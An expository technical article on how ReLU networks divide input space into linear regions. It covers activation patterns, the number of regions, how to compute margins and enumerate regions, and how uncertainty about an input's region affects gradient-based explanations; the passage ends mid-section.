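# Linear regions of ReLU networks and the use of region uncertainty in explaining predictions

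## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The network computes a piecewise-linear function, which means it divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions and its output on each region is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant). An exact formula with one coefficient per feature therefore describes the network's behaviour around a particular input, however many weights the network has.

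Researchers use that formula to explain individual predictions, but it holds only inside its own region. Sensor noise or a slightly altered pixel can move the input into a region where a different formula applies. Region uncertainty is uncertainty about which region an input belongs to, and therefore which formula applies to it. In *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, Chaudhari and Moura (2025) treat the inputs as random and ask how likely the network is to apply each of its affine functions. Other work uses such probabilities to build explanations that change less abruptly from one input to the next.

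### Neurons, gates and activation patterns

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. In a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output, the neuron then applies ReLU and passes max(0, z) to the next layer. The output layer usually applies no ReLU and only computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

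A ReLU neuron is on when its pre-activation z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Its gate is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the activation pattern of an input is the list of all the network's gate values for that input. A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, although some authors define the regions by where the network's function stops being affine. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two definitions.

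A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this. Its pre-activations and output are

z1 = x1 + x2 − 1

z2 = x1 − x2

f = ReLU(z1) − 2 ReLU(z2)

At the input x = (0.8, 0.7), z1 is 0.5 and z2 is 0.1. Both gates are on, and f = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The first neuron's gate switches between on and off at the line x1 + x2 = 1, and the second neuron's gate does so at the line x1 = x2. These lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges.

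| Gates (z1, z2) | Where | f on this region | Sample input | f there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + 3x2 − 1 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −2x1 + 2x2 | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.6 |
| (0, 0) | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0 |

### Fixed gates make every layer affine

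ReLU is nonlinear only because its gate can change. When the gate is fixed, ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and the same holds for a whole layer. Let h_l be the vector of pre-activations in layer l, g_l the vector of gates, and diag(g_l) the diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are those gates. Then ReLU(h_l) = diag(g_l) h_l.

Let W_l be the weight matrix of layer l and b_l its vector of biases. The first layer is affine in the input to begin with:

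h_1 = W_1 x + b_1

Every later layer takes the gated values of the layer before it:

h_l = W_l diag(g_(l−1)) h_(l−1) + b_l

Now suppose that the previous layer is already an affine function of the input, h_(l−1) = C_(l−1) x + d_(l−1). Substituting this into the line above and collecting the terms that contain x gives h_l = C_l x + d_l, with

C_l = W_l diag(g_(l−1)) C_(l−1)

d_l = W_l diag(g_(l−1)) d_(l−1) + b_l

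The recursion starts from C_1 = W_1 and d_1 = b_1. At the output layer L it gives f(x) = C_L x + d_L, where C_L and d_L define the region's local affine map. Chaudhari and Moura use the same recursion but write the gate vector as z, so their first line is C_l = W_l diag(z_(l−1)) C_(l−1). In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) multiply the same matrices out into a single product. Both derivations are exact.

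In the example, W_1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b_1 is (−1, 0), W_2 is (1, −2) and b_2 is zero. With both gates on, C_2 is the first row minus twice the second, (1, 1) − 2(1, −1) = (−1, 3), and d_2 is −1. Together they give the formula −x1 + 3x2 − 1 in the table. Switching the second gate off removes the second row from the sum, so C_2 becomes (1, 1) and d_2 stays at −1.

The same coefficients can be calculated as a sum over paths, a formula that Hanin and Rolnick (2019) use in one of their proofs in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Each route from an input feature to the output contributes the product of its weights if every neuron along it is on, and the feature's coefficient is the sum of these contributions. Feature x1 reaches the output through the first neuron with the product 1 × 1 = 1 and through the second with 1 × (−2) = −2, so its coefficient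 is −1. For x2, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × (−2) = 2, so its coefficient is 3. Switching a neuron off removes every route through it, so in a deep network, switching a single early neuron can change the coefficient of every feature at once.

### Why each region is convex

The matrix C_l depends only on the gates of layers before l. Once those are fixed, the condition that neuron i of layer l is on is a single linear inequality in the input: entry i of C_l x + d_l is greater than zero. The condition that it is off is the same inequality reversed, with zero included. An activation pattern thus amounts to a list of linear inequalities, one for each hidden neuron, and its region is the set of inputs that satisfy them all. (The lemma in which Chaudhari and Moura write this down has a minus sign in front of d, where their own recursion requires a plus.)

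Each inequality holds on one side of a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. One side of a hyperplane is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The intersection of convex sets is convex, so the region is too. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) gives this argument in two sentences, and Hanin and Rolnick carry it out by induction over the layers. Convexity implies that if two inputs have the same activation pattern, so does every input on the segment between them, and the network computes the same affine function along the whole segment.

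Papers usually call these regions polytopes, whether or not they are bounded. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, reserve that word for bounded sets and would call the four unbounded wedges of the example polyhedral sets. The distinction does not matter here. In a network without biases, every region is a cone with its tip at the origin.

Many patterns have no region because their inequalities contradict one another. Sudjianto and colleagues built a toy network with two neurons in its first hidden layer and four in its second. In the part of the input space where only the first of the two is on, with output a, the second-layer pre-activations are a − 0.3, a/2 − 0.3, a/3 − 0.3 and a/4 − 0.3. These neurons switch on in order as a passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, so no input there can have the last two on and the first two off. Only five of the sixteen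 on/off combinations of the four neurons occur there.

### Straight boundaries and bent ones

Each neuron in the first hidden layer applies the same weights to every input, so the inputs at which it switches between inactive and active form a hyperplane. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a single-hidden-layer network as an arrangement of these hyperplanes, one for each neuron.

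In deeper layers, however, a neuron's pre-activation is affine only where the earlier gates are fixed, and its coefficients change from one region of the earlier layers to the next. The neuron's boundary is therefore flat inside each of those regions and can bend where it crosses from one to another. The pieces join because the pre-activation is continuous. Such a boundary is usually called a bent hyperplane.

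Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer containing one neuron, with the pre-activation

z3 = ReLU(z1) − 2 ReLU(z2) − 0.2

This equals f − 0.2, so the neuron switches where f = 0.2, and the boundary can be read from the table. The boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1.2 where only z1 is on, and −x1 + 3x2 = 1.2 where both gates are on. In the other two regions f is zero or negative, so the neuron is off throughout and there is no boundary. The two pieces meet at (0.6, 0.6), on the line x1 = x2, where the second neuron switches. The boundary's slope changes there from −1 on the left to 1/3 on the right. The boundary splits two of the four regions, making six in total. Three gates allow eight patterns, but two of them cannot occur because the third neuron is never on while the first is off.

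Hanin and Rolnick prove that, except for a negligible set of weights and biases, a neuron's boundary bends only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The resulting shapes can be more complicated than a line with one bend. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows an example with two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The three first-layer boundaries are lines that divide the plane into seven regions, a triangle and six others around it. The second-layer neuron's boundary forms a closed loop around the triangle, bending wherever it crosses one of the lines. It splits each of the six outer regions in two, which brings the total to thirteen. A neuron's boundary can also consist of several disconnected parts. Gaines and Bi also note that, for almost all choices of weights, two regions on either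 side of a shared face differ in the state of exactly one neuron. An input that crosses a boundary at a typical point therefore switches only one neuron on or off, whatever the boundary's shape.

The output layer contributes no boundaries because it has no activation function to switch on or off (*Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks*, 2025).

### A continuous function with a jumping gradient

The output of a ReLU network is continuous. A neuron's gate flips only where its pre-activation is zero, and there the neuron outputs zero either way. The formulas of neighbouring regions therefore agree along their common boundary. In the example, −x1 + 3x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 − 1 both reduce to 2x1 − 1 on the line x1 = x2.

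The slopes on either side of a boundary can differ. The input gradient of f is the vector of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that feature grows and the others stay fixed. Inside a region, the gradient is constant and equal to C_L. On the (1, 1) side of the line x1 = x2 the gradient is (−1, 3), and on the (1, 0) side it is (1, 1). The gradient changes abruptly at the line, so it is the same a millionth of a unit from the boundary as it is deep inside the same region.

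The path formula gives the size and direction of the jump. Switching the second neuron off removes its contribution to the gradient, which is its output weight times its weight vector: −2 × (1, −1) = (−2, 2). Subtracting this from (−1, 3) gives (1, 1). In a deeper network, the output weight is replaced by the total weight of all the open paths from the flipped neuron to the output, and the weight vector is replaced by the input gradient of the neuron's pre-activation. In both cases the jump is perpendicular to the boundary, so the formulas for the two regions give the same change in f when the input moves along the boundary and differ only when it moves across. For example, a step of (1, 1) along the boundary raises f by 2 under both formulas.

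On a boundary, the gradient usually does not exist, and the value of the gate is a matter of convention (off, under the definition above). Boundaries have zero volume, so the gradient exists at almost every input.

### Leaky ReLU, max-pooling and other operations

Very little of this depends on ReLU in particular. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, show that a broad class of networks applies the same affine map to all inputs in a region. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive slope where ReLU sets them to zero, fits the recursion if the gate's off value is set to that slope. Max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest value in a group. As long as the same member stays largest, the operation copies that member, which is a linear map, and the boundaries lie where two members tie for largest. Convolution and average pooling are affine, so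 they add no boundaries. Balestriero and Baraniuk give the resulting formulas for convolutional networks and for residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers.

Chaudhari and Moura extend the activation pattern to more complex piecewise-linear activations by recording the slope at which each neuron operates. They note that if an activation has the same slope on two separate intervals, one pattern can correspond to several disconnected polytopes. Hanin and Rolnick instead record which interval each neuron's pre-activation falls in, so every region is convex for any piecewise-linear activation.

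### Attribution and the input gradient

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. In a ReLU network, the coefficients of the local affine map are an obvious candidate, since they are the input gradient and describe exactly how the output responds to each feature within the region. Montúfar and colleagues used this idea in 2014 to see what the hidden units of a trained network respond to. They tracked which linear piece was in use at an example and displayed its weights. Sudjianto and colleagues built a toolkit for interpreting networks with such local models. *REALM* (2026) merges the many small regions of a network into a few larger regimes and fits a simple linear model to each.

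For the example input (0.8, 0.7), the gradient scores are −1 for x1 and 3 for x2, so raising x1 a little lowers the output. Subtracting 0.06 from x1 and adding it to x2 gives the input (0.74, 0.76). There z2 = −0.02, the second gate is off, and both scores are 1, so raising x1 a little raises the output. Each statement is exactly true in its own region. But if the two features were measurements with an error of 0.1 either way, the recorded values would not be enough to tell which side of the boundary the true input was on, or whether the score for x1 should be positive or negative. It is therefore unclear which affine function should explain an input close to a boundary.

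## How many linear regions there are and how they are arranged

How often an input falls near a boundary depends on how densely the boundaries fill the input space. Most research has studied this by counting regions, because the count became a standard measure of the complexity of the functions a network can compute. A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, so it has at most 2^N regions. The actual number depends on the number of input features, how the neurons are arranged in layers, and the weights.

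### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the neurons' hyperplanes alone divide the input space. When there are two inputs, the first line makes two regions. A second line that crosses it has two pieces, one on each side of the crossing, and each piece splits a region in two, which makes four. A third line crosses the others at two points, so it has three pieces and brings the total to seven. In d dimensions, each new hyperplane likewise adds one region for every piece into which the earlier hyperplanes cut it. The total for n neurons is

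R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Montúfar and colleagues take this formula from a theorem that Zaslavsky published in 1975. It gives the maximum, which a layer reaches only if its hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that moving them slightly would not change the number of regions. Three lines through a single point make six regions rather than seven, and three parallel lines make four.

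For the example network, with two neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Ten neurons with two inputs make at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 1,024 patterns never occur. With ten or more inputs, ten neurons can produce all 1,024. When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d / d!. For 100 neurons and two inputs, this approximation gives 5,000, and the exact value is 5,051.

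### How depth multiplies regions

The maximum number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. Montúfar and colleagues prove this with a construction in which the early layers map several parts of the input space onto the same values. Any boundary that a later layer adds then appears once in each of those parts, much as one cut through folded paper leaves several cuts when the paper is unfolded.

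Two neurons are enough to fold a single input:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The function t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each half of the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so applying t again repeats the full rise and fall inside each half. This makes four linear pieces, and every further layer doubles the number. Ten layers of two neurons produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while the same 20 neurons in one layer would divide the whole line into at most 21.

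For d inputs, the construction splits each layer into d groups, and each group folds one feature as many times as it has neurons. The last hidden layer then cuts the folded space with hyperplanes in general position. If the L hidden layers have widths n_1 to n_L, all at least d, the maximum number of regions is at least

⌊n_1/d⌋^d × ... × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × R(n_L, d)

where the brackets mean rounding down.

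*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) tightens both the lower and upper bounds on the maximum number of regions. For layers of at least 3d neurons, its lower bound replaces each ⌊n_l/d⌋ in the product with ⌊n_l/d⌋ + 1. Its upper bound accounts for dimensions lost between layers. If only k neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output can vary in at most k independent directions there. Later layers cannot restore the lost directions, so they can divide that region only as finely as hyperplanes divide a k-dimensional space. With a single input and at least three neurons per layer, the two bounds are equal, so the maximum is exactly (n_1 + 1) × ... × (n_L + 1).

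The formulas give these values for twelve neurons and two inputs:

| Arrangement | Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 12 | Exact maximum | 79 |
| Two layers of 6 | Lower bound on the maximum, Montúfar and colleagues | 198 |
| Two layers of 6 | Lower bound on the maximum, Serra and colleagues | 352 |
| Two layers of 6 | Upper bound, Serra and colleagues | 484 |
| Any | Number of conceivable patterns | 4,096 |

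Depth does not always increase the number of regions. Serra and colleagues also prove that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can have more regions than the same neurons split into several equal layers. The single layer can then reach all 2^N activation patterns of its N neurons, but a deep network cannot, because wherever its whole first layer is off, every later neuron receives constant inputs and cannot switch on or off.

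### Typical and trained networks

These maxima require carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, asked how many regions a network has when its weights are random, as they are at the start of training. A neuron adds many regions along a line only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. That requires either large swings in the pre-activation or small ones centred precisely on zero, and random weights of ordinary size rarely produce either. On average, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of regions per unit of length, whatever layer it is in, so the number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of neurons and does not grow exponentially with depth.

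Folded structures are also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network that computes a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth, much of the sawtooth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues note that a small enough change preserves every region, because each has positive volume, but the change may have to be tiny.

In their second paper of that year, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to d inputs. For a network with N ≥ d neurons, the expected number of regions per unit volume in any sufficiently large cube is at most

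(T N)^d / d!

where T is a constant. The theorem applies to networks without shared weights, which excludes convolutional ones, and it requires the weights and biases to be random with a continuous distribution. It also assumes a limit on the typical size of each neuron's input gradient and a limit on how tightly the biases cluster around particular values. T depends on these two limits. Wide networks satisfy the assumptions at a standard initialization, but nothing guarantees that the limits stay moderate during training, as Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge.

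They therefore measured how the number of regions changes during training. In the first paper, they trained networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. The count started close to the number of neurons, N, dipped early in training and then recovered, staying near its initial value over 20 passes through the data. In the second, they counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. These counts started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons, and again changed little.

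In a harder test, Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should be useful. The network started with about 4,608 regions, and the number rose only by a small factor during training. According to the lower bound of Serra and colleagues, the same architecture can have more than 44 million regions.

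In the first paper, Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary. Throughout training on MNIST, the mean distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. For N = 192 neurons, that is about 0.002 to 0.008 in input units. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so the mean is a poor estimate of the distance for any particular input.

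Much longer training may reduce the number of regions near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) describes experiments by Humayun and colleagues (2024) in which this number dropped sharply late in training. The drop coincided with greater resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

Typical region counts are small only in comparison with the maximum. Because a network with 192 neurons and 784 inputs has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem gives it a limit of 2^192 regions per unit volume, or about 6 × 10^57. Their counts of a few thousand or tens of thousands come from two-dimensional inputs or slices.

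### Six definitions of a region

Counts from different papers are not always comparable. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions in common use. All six give four regions for the example network. They disagree if the network also has the second-layer neuron z3 = f − 0.2 from the previous section and outputs ReLU(z3):

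| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same pattern | 6 |
| Proper activation region | The same, if the set has positive volume | 6 |
| Convex region | One cell in the smallest division of the space into convex cells on which the function is affine | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
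| Closed connected region | The same, without the requirement that the set be open | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible set on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 |

The output is zero on four of the six activation regions. Those four form one connected area with an inward corner at (0.6, 0.6), so covering it takes two convex cells. The first two definitions depend on the network's neurons, while the other four depend only on the function the network computes.

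The definitions that agree here can give different counts for other networks. In the three-layer folding network, no other input shares the pattern of the input 0.5, so this single point is an activation region but not a proper one. If a function is zero on two opposite quadrants of the plane, which touch only at the origin, the quadrants are two open connected regions but one closed connected region. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the counts never increase from the top of the list to the bottom. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for almost all weights, most activation regions have different gradients, so the counts usually differ only modestly.

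Counting regions is hard under every definition. For one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, but finding the exact number is #P-hard, meaning at least as difficult as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. The binomial sum gives the exact number only for hyperplanes in general position, so it does not solve the problem.

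With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the function has more than one region is NP-hard under the last four definitions. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero except in small cubes around the formula's solutions. If the formula has no solution, the network has a single region, so checking for a second region would reveal whether the formula has a solution. With three or more hidden layers and d inputs, estimating the number of regions to within any factor smaller than 2^d + 1 is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether the problems are easier for networks trained by gradient descent.

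### How regions adjoin

Two regions are neighbours if they share a face, a flat piece of boundary with dimension d − 1, where d is the dimension of the input space. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, regions have at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. Every region also has at least d neighbours, or at least as many as there are first-layer neurons if that number is smaller.

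Each face borders two regions, so the average number of faces per region is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. The two lines of the example network give an average of 2. Three lines in general position have nine faces and make seven regions, for an average of 18/7, or about 2.6. In Gaines and Bi's network with thirteen regions, where a closed loop surrounds a triangle, the average is 42/13, or about 3.2. For a hundred lines in general position, it is 3.96, just under the limit of 4. Gaines and Bi prove the limit for deep networks by removing one neuron's boundary at a time and tracking how many regions and faces merge.

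They also bound how far apart two regions can be. In a network of depth ℓ whose widest layer has m neurons, any two regions are connected by a path that crosses at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces. This bound does not depend on the input dimension, even though the number of regions can grow exponentially with that dimension.

Their 2026 measurements cover networks of several sizes, trained on synthetic data and three benchmark datasets. The average number of neighbours per region quickly approached 2d, where d is the number of inputs, as the networks grew. In an illustrative network with two inputs, it was 3.27. The distribution of neighbour counts had a single peak just below 2d and a longer tail towards high values. Regions that contained data points, which matter most for explaining predictions, had more neighbours on average than empty ones.

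### Region counts and behaviour

Every region counts equally, regardless of its size, its distance from the data, or how much its affine function differs from those of its neighbours. If the example network had a third first-layer neuron, ReLU(x1 − 0.75), with an output weight of 0.001, it would have seven regions instead of four, but no gradient score would change by more than 0.001.

Serra and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in trained networks. They divided 22 neurons between two hidden layers in different ways, trained ten networks for each division on MNIST, and counted every linear region within the range of valid pixel values. The count was related to accuracy when neither layer was very narrow, but networks with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still perform poorly.

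Patel and Montúfar cite Gamba and colleagues (2022), who also argued that the exact count may not be the best measure of complexity and proposed a more robust measure of nonlinearity. Patel and Montúfar's own alternative is local complexity, the average density of boundaries around the data. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly, and calculate the expected amount of boundary per unit volume around an input. Averaging this density over the data gives the local complexity. Each neuron with an open path to the output contributes approximately

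(length of the pre-activation's input gradient) × (density of the noise at the pre-activation's value)

to the density at an input, averaged over the noise. A neuron contributes most when its pre-activation is close to zero, because a small shift can then move its boundary onto the input.

In the original example network with σ = 0.1, both gradients have length √2. At (0.8, 0.7), the second neuron's pre-activation is 0.1, where the noise density is 2.42, so it contributes about √2 × 2.42 ≈ 3.42. The first neuron's pre-activation is 0.5, which is five standard deviations from zero, so its contribution is negligible. At (2, 0), the pre-activations are 1 and 2, and both contributions are practically zero. The network has four regions, but only the first input is likely to change region under a small disturbance.

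Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity limits how much the function can vary over the data, which connects it to robustness. But the boundary density does not depend on how much the gradient changes at a boundary. The extra neuron with the output weight of 0.001 would add 3.52 to the density at (0.8, 0.7), more than doubling it, but would barely change the gradient. Anyone using boundary density to judge an explanation therefore also needs to compare the affine functions on the two sides of a boundary.

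Most networks have too many regions to list the linear function on each one. But each region is defined by one inequality per neuron, so a region in a network with 192 neurons has at most 192 neighbours, even though the network can have up to 2^192 regions. Explanation methods therefore start from a single input and examine the region that contains it, the nearby boundaries and the regions that small changes to the input can reach.

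## Finding an input's region and its distance from the boundary

When an input is known exactly, one forward pass is enough to find its region. The pass computes every hidden neuron's pre-activation, and the signs of these values give the activation pattern. The recursion for C_l and d_l then uses the pattern to compute the local affine map and the positions of the region's boundaries, which determine how far the input can move before the map stops being valid.

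### One inequality per neuron

Let z_j be the pre-activation of neuron j at an input x, and let ∇z_j be its input gradient, which is the neuron's row of C_l. As long as no earlier gate changes, the neuron's pre-activation at another input x′ is exactly

z_j + ∇z_j · (x′ − x)

Let s_j be 1 if the neuron is on at x and −1 if it is off. The inequalities that define the region then become

s_j (z_j + ∇z_j · (x′ − x)) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron j

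Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, write the inequalities in this form, with the boundary included. In the running example at (0.8, 0.7), the inequalities reduce to the two conditions in the table, x1′ + x2′ ≥ 1 and x1′ ≥ x2′.

Computing the gradients takes more work than computing the gates. Lee and colleagues obtain all the gradients with a number of forward passes proportional to the number of input features, and these passes can run in parallel. This works because the network is affine while its gates stay fixed, so raising one feature by one unit changes each pre-activation by exactly its partial derivative with respect to that feature. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 features, so for inputs of that size they use a random subset of the passes.

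### Removing redundant inequalities

A network with N hidden neurons gives a list of N inequalities, but the region often has fewer faces. Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, note that the list is usually longer than necessary. The running example shows this once it has the second-layer neuron z3 = ReLU(z1) − 2 ReLU(z2) − 0.2. At (0.8, 0.7) all three neurons are on, and the inequalities are

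x1 + x2 ≥ 1

x1 − x2 ≥ 0

−x1 + 3x2 ≥ 1.2

The first inequality is redundant. Adding twice the second to the third gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2, so any input that satisfies the second and third also satisfies the first.

Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities, can perform this check for any region. To test an inequality, a program minimizes its left side subject to all the others. Here the minimum of x1 + x2 is 1.2, at (0.6, 0.6). Since this is above 1, the program can delete the inequality without changing the region. It then tests the next inequality against those that remain.

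Ponomarchuk and colleagues use a linear program to test whether a region is bounded. They found that duplicate inequalities could make the test give wrong answers, and that one standard solver failed on the numbers in their problems while another succeeded. They also note that a network with fewer neurons than inputs has no bounded regions, because some direction of movement leaves every pre-activation unchanged. For example, every region of an MNIST network with 192 neurons and 784 inputs extends to infinity in some directions, even if the input is close to the nearest face.

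### The margin

The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest boundary of its region. The quickest way to bring a neuron's pre-activation to zero is to move straight along its gradient, or straight against it. Each unit of distance then changes the pre-activation by ||∇z_j||, the gradient's length, so the neuron's hyperplane is |z_j| / ||∇z_j|| away. A ball around the input fits inside the region if it stays on the correct side of every hyperplane. The largest such ball has the radius

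margin = min over j of |z_j| / ||∇z_j||

| Neuron | z at (0.8, 0.7) | ∇z | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.354 |
| 2 | 0.1 | (1, −1) | 0.071 |
| 3 (extended network only) | 0.1 | (−1, 3) | 0.032 |

The margin of the original network is 0.071, and the nearest boundary point is (0.75, 0.75). The third neuron reduces the margin to 0.032. Redundant inequalities do not affect the result, because their hyperplanes are never closer than the region's nearest face.

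The minimum is exact, but the other distances may be wrong because a deeper neuron's boundary bends where earlier gates change, while the formula measures the distance to a straight extension of the local piece. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) states that an individual distance is correct if the nearest point on the extended hyperplane lies in the region where the neuron's formula holds. At (0.56, 0.54), for example, the formula puts the third neuron's hyperplane 0.044 away. The nearest point on that hyperplane lies across the line x1 = x2, where the second gate is off and the third neuron follows a different formula. The third neuron's actual boundary is 0.072 away, at its bend. The margin is still correct because the second neuron's boundary is closer, at 0.014. In general, every gate keeps its value up to the first crossing, so every extension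 is accurate up to that distance.

Crossing a boundary may also leave the network's function unchanged. If the extended network outputs ReLU(z3), its output is zero around (0.56, 0.54), and the gradient does not change until the input has moved 0.072. The margin of 0.014 is therefore only a lower bound on the distance to a change in gradient. Lee and colleagues note that this is true in general.

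These distances are Euclidean. If each feature can instead vary independently by up to ε, the possible inputs form a box, and the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the original example this gives 0.1/2 = 0.05, so a measurement error of 0.1 in each feature can move the input into another region. To check whether a step in a given direction stays within the region, Lee and colleagues need only compare the activation patterns at its two ends, because regions are convex.

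### Listing the regions around an input

When the possible inputs extend beyond the margin, an explanation may have to account for several regions. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, give an algorithm that lists every region within a bounded, flat-sided part of the input space. It needs the network's weights, the inequalities that describe the chosen area, and one starting point inside it. It processes one layer at a time:

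1. For each neuron in the first layer, check with linear programs whether its hyperplane crosses the area. If it does not, the neuron's gate is constant there.
2. Build the region that contains the starting point from the signs of the remaining neurons.
3. Find the centre of the largest ball inside this region, again by linear programming, and keep it as a representative input. Remove redundant inequalities and record the region unless it is already on the list.
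4. Cross each face that belongs to a neuron by reversing its inequality. If a linear program finds that the new region is not empty, add it to the queue.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty. Then treat each region as a new area and subdivide it with the neurons of the next layer.

The search finds every region of positive volume. Each area is convex, so a straight segment between points in any two of its regions stays inside it. The segment can be shifted slightly, if necessary, so that it crosses one hyperplane at a time. The regions it passes through then form a chain of neighbours that the search can follow.

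For a box that extends 0.1 in each direction from (0.8, 0.7), the first step gives a lower bound of 0.3 on z1, so only the second neuron can switch. The original network has two regions in the box. The extended network has three, because the third neuron splits only the region where the second neuron is on.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs. For d inputs and L layers of n neurons, the worst-case number of linear programs grows like L × n^(dL + 1), which is about 10^26 for four inputs and four layers of 32 neurons. Real partitions are much smaller. Wei and colleagues found 2,294,901 regions for a trained network of this size, in the box where every feature lies between −1 and 1. With five inputs, the largest network they report is a single layer of 64 neurons, which had 2,149,855 regions. They reached ten layers with two inputs. For convolutional networks trained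 on images, they counted regions only in two-dimensional views. They acknowledge that the method may not scale to very wide or deep networks or to areas with many dimensions. A small box reduces the computation because fewer neurons can switch on or off inside it.

### The whole network as a list of formulas

In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) give an algorithm that translates a network over its whole input domain into pairs. Each pair contains a linear formula and the polyhedron on which it holds, like a row of the running example's table. The algorithm applies to networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose outputs are cut off at 0 and 1, so the output neurons also add boundaries.

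In the worked example, the hidden neurons compute 4x1/3 − x2 and x1 − x2 + 1/2, and the output neuron adds their ReLU outputs and 1/2. At the input (1/8, 1/2), the first hidden neuron is off and the second is on, so the network computes x1 − x2 + 1, which equals 5/8. This formula holds wherever 4x1/3 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 + 1/2. The two conditions from the output cut-off are redundant in this region.

Such a list can sometimes become a single expression built from maxima and minima, with no mention of regions. This requires what Preto and Finger call the lattice property. For any two regions i and j, some formula on the list must lie at or below formula i throughout region i and at or above formula j throughout region j. The running example has an expression of this kind:

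f = max( min(0, −2x1 + 2x2), min(x1 + x2 − 1, −x1 + 3x2 − 1) )

At (0.8, 0.7) this is max(−0.2, 0.3) = 0.3, as before. If a list lacks the lattice property, splitting some regions further will eventually give it that property.

With a complete list of regions, one can answer questions about all inputs at once, such as where the coefficient of x1 is negative. But Preto and Finger warn that the list may be exponentially larger than the network. To explain a single prediction, one can search a small area instead and avoid most of the work of building the list.

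### Bounding the number of regions in a small ball

If an upper limit on the number of regions near an input is enough, counting them can be unnecessary. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, calculate how many neurons might switch between active and inactive inside a ball of radius r around the input. If that number is C, the ball contains at most 2^C regions.

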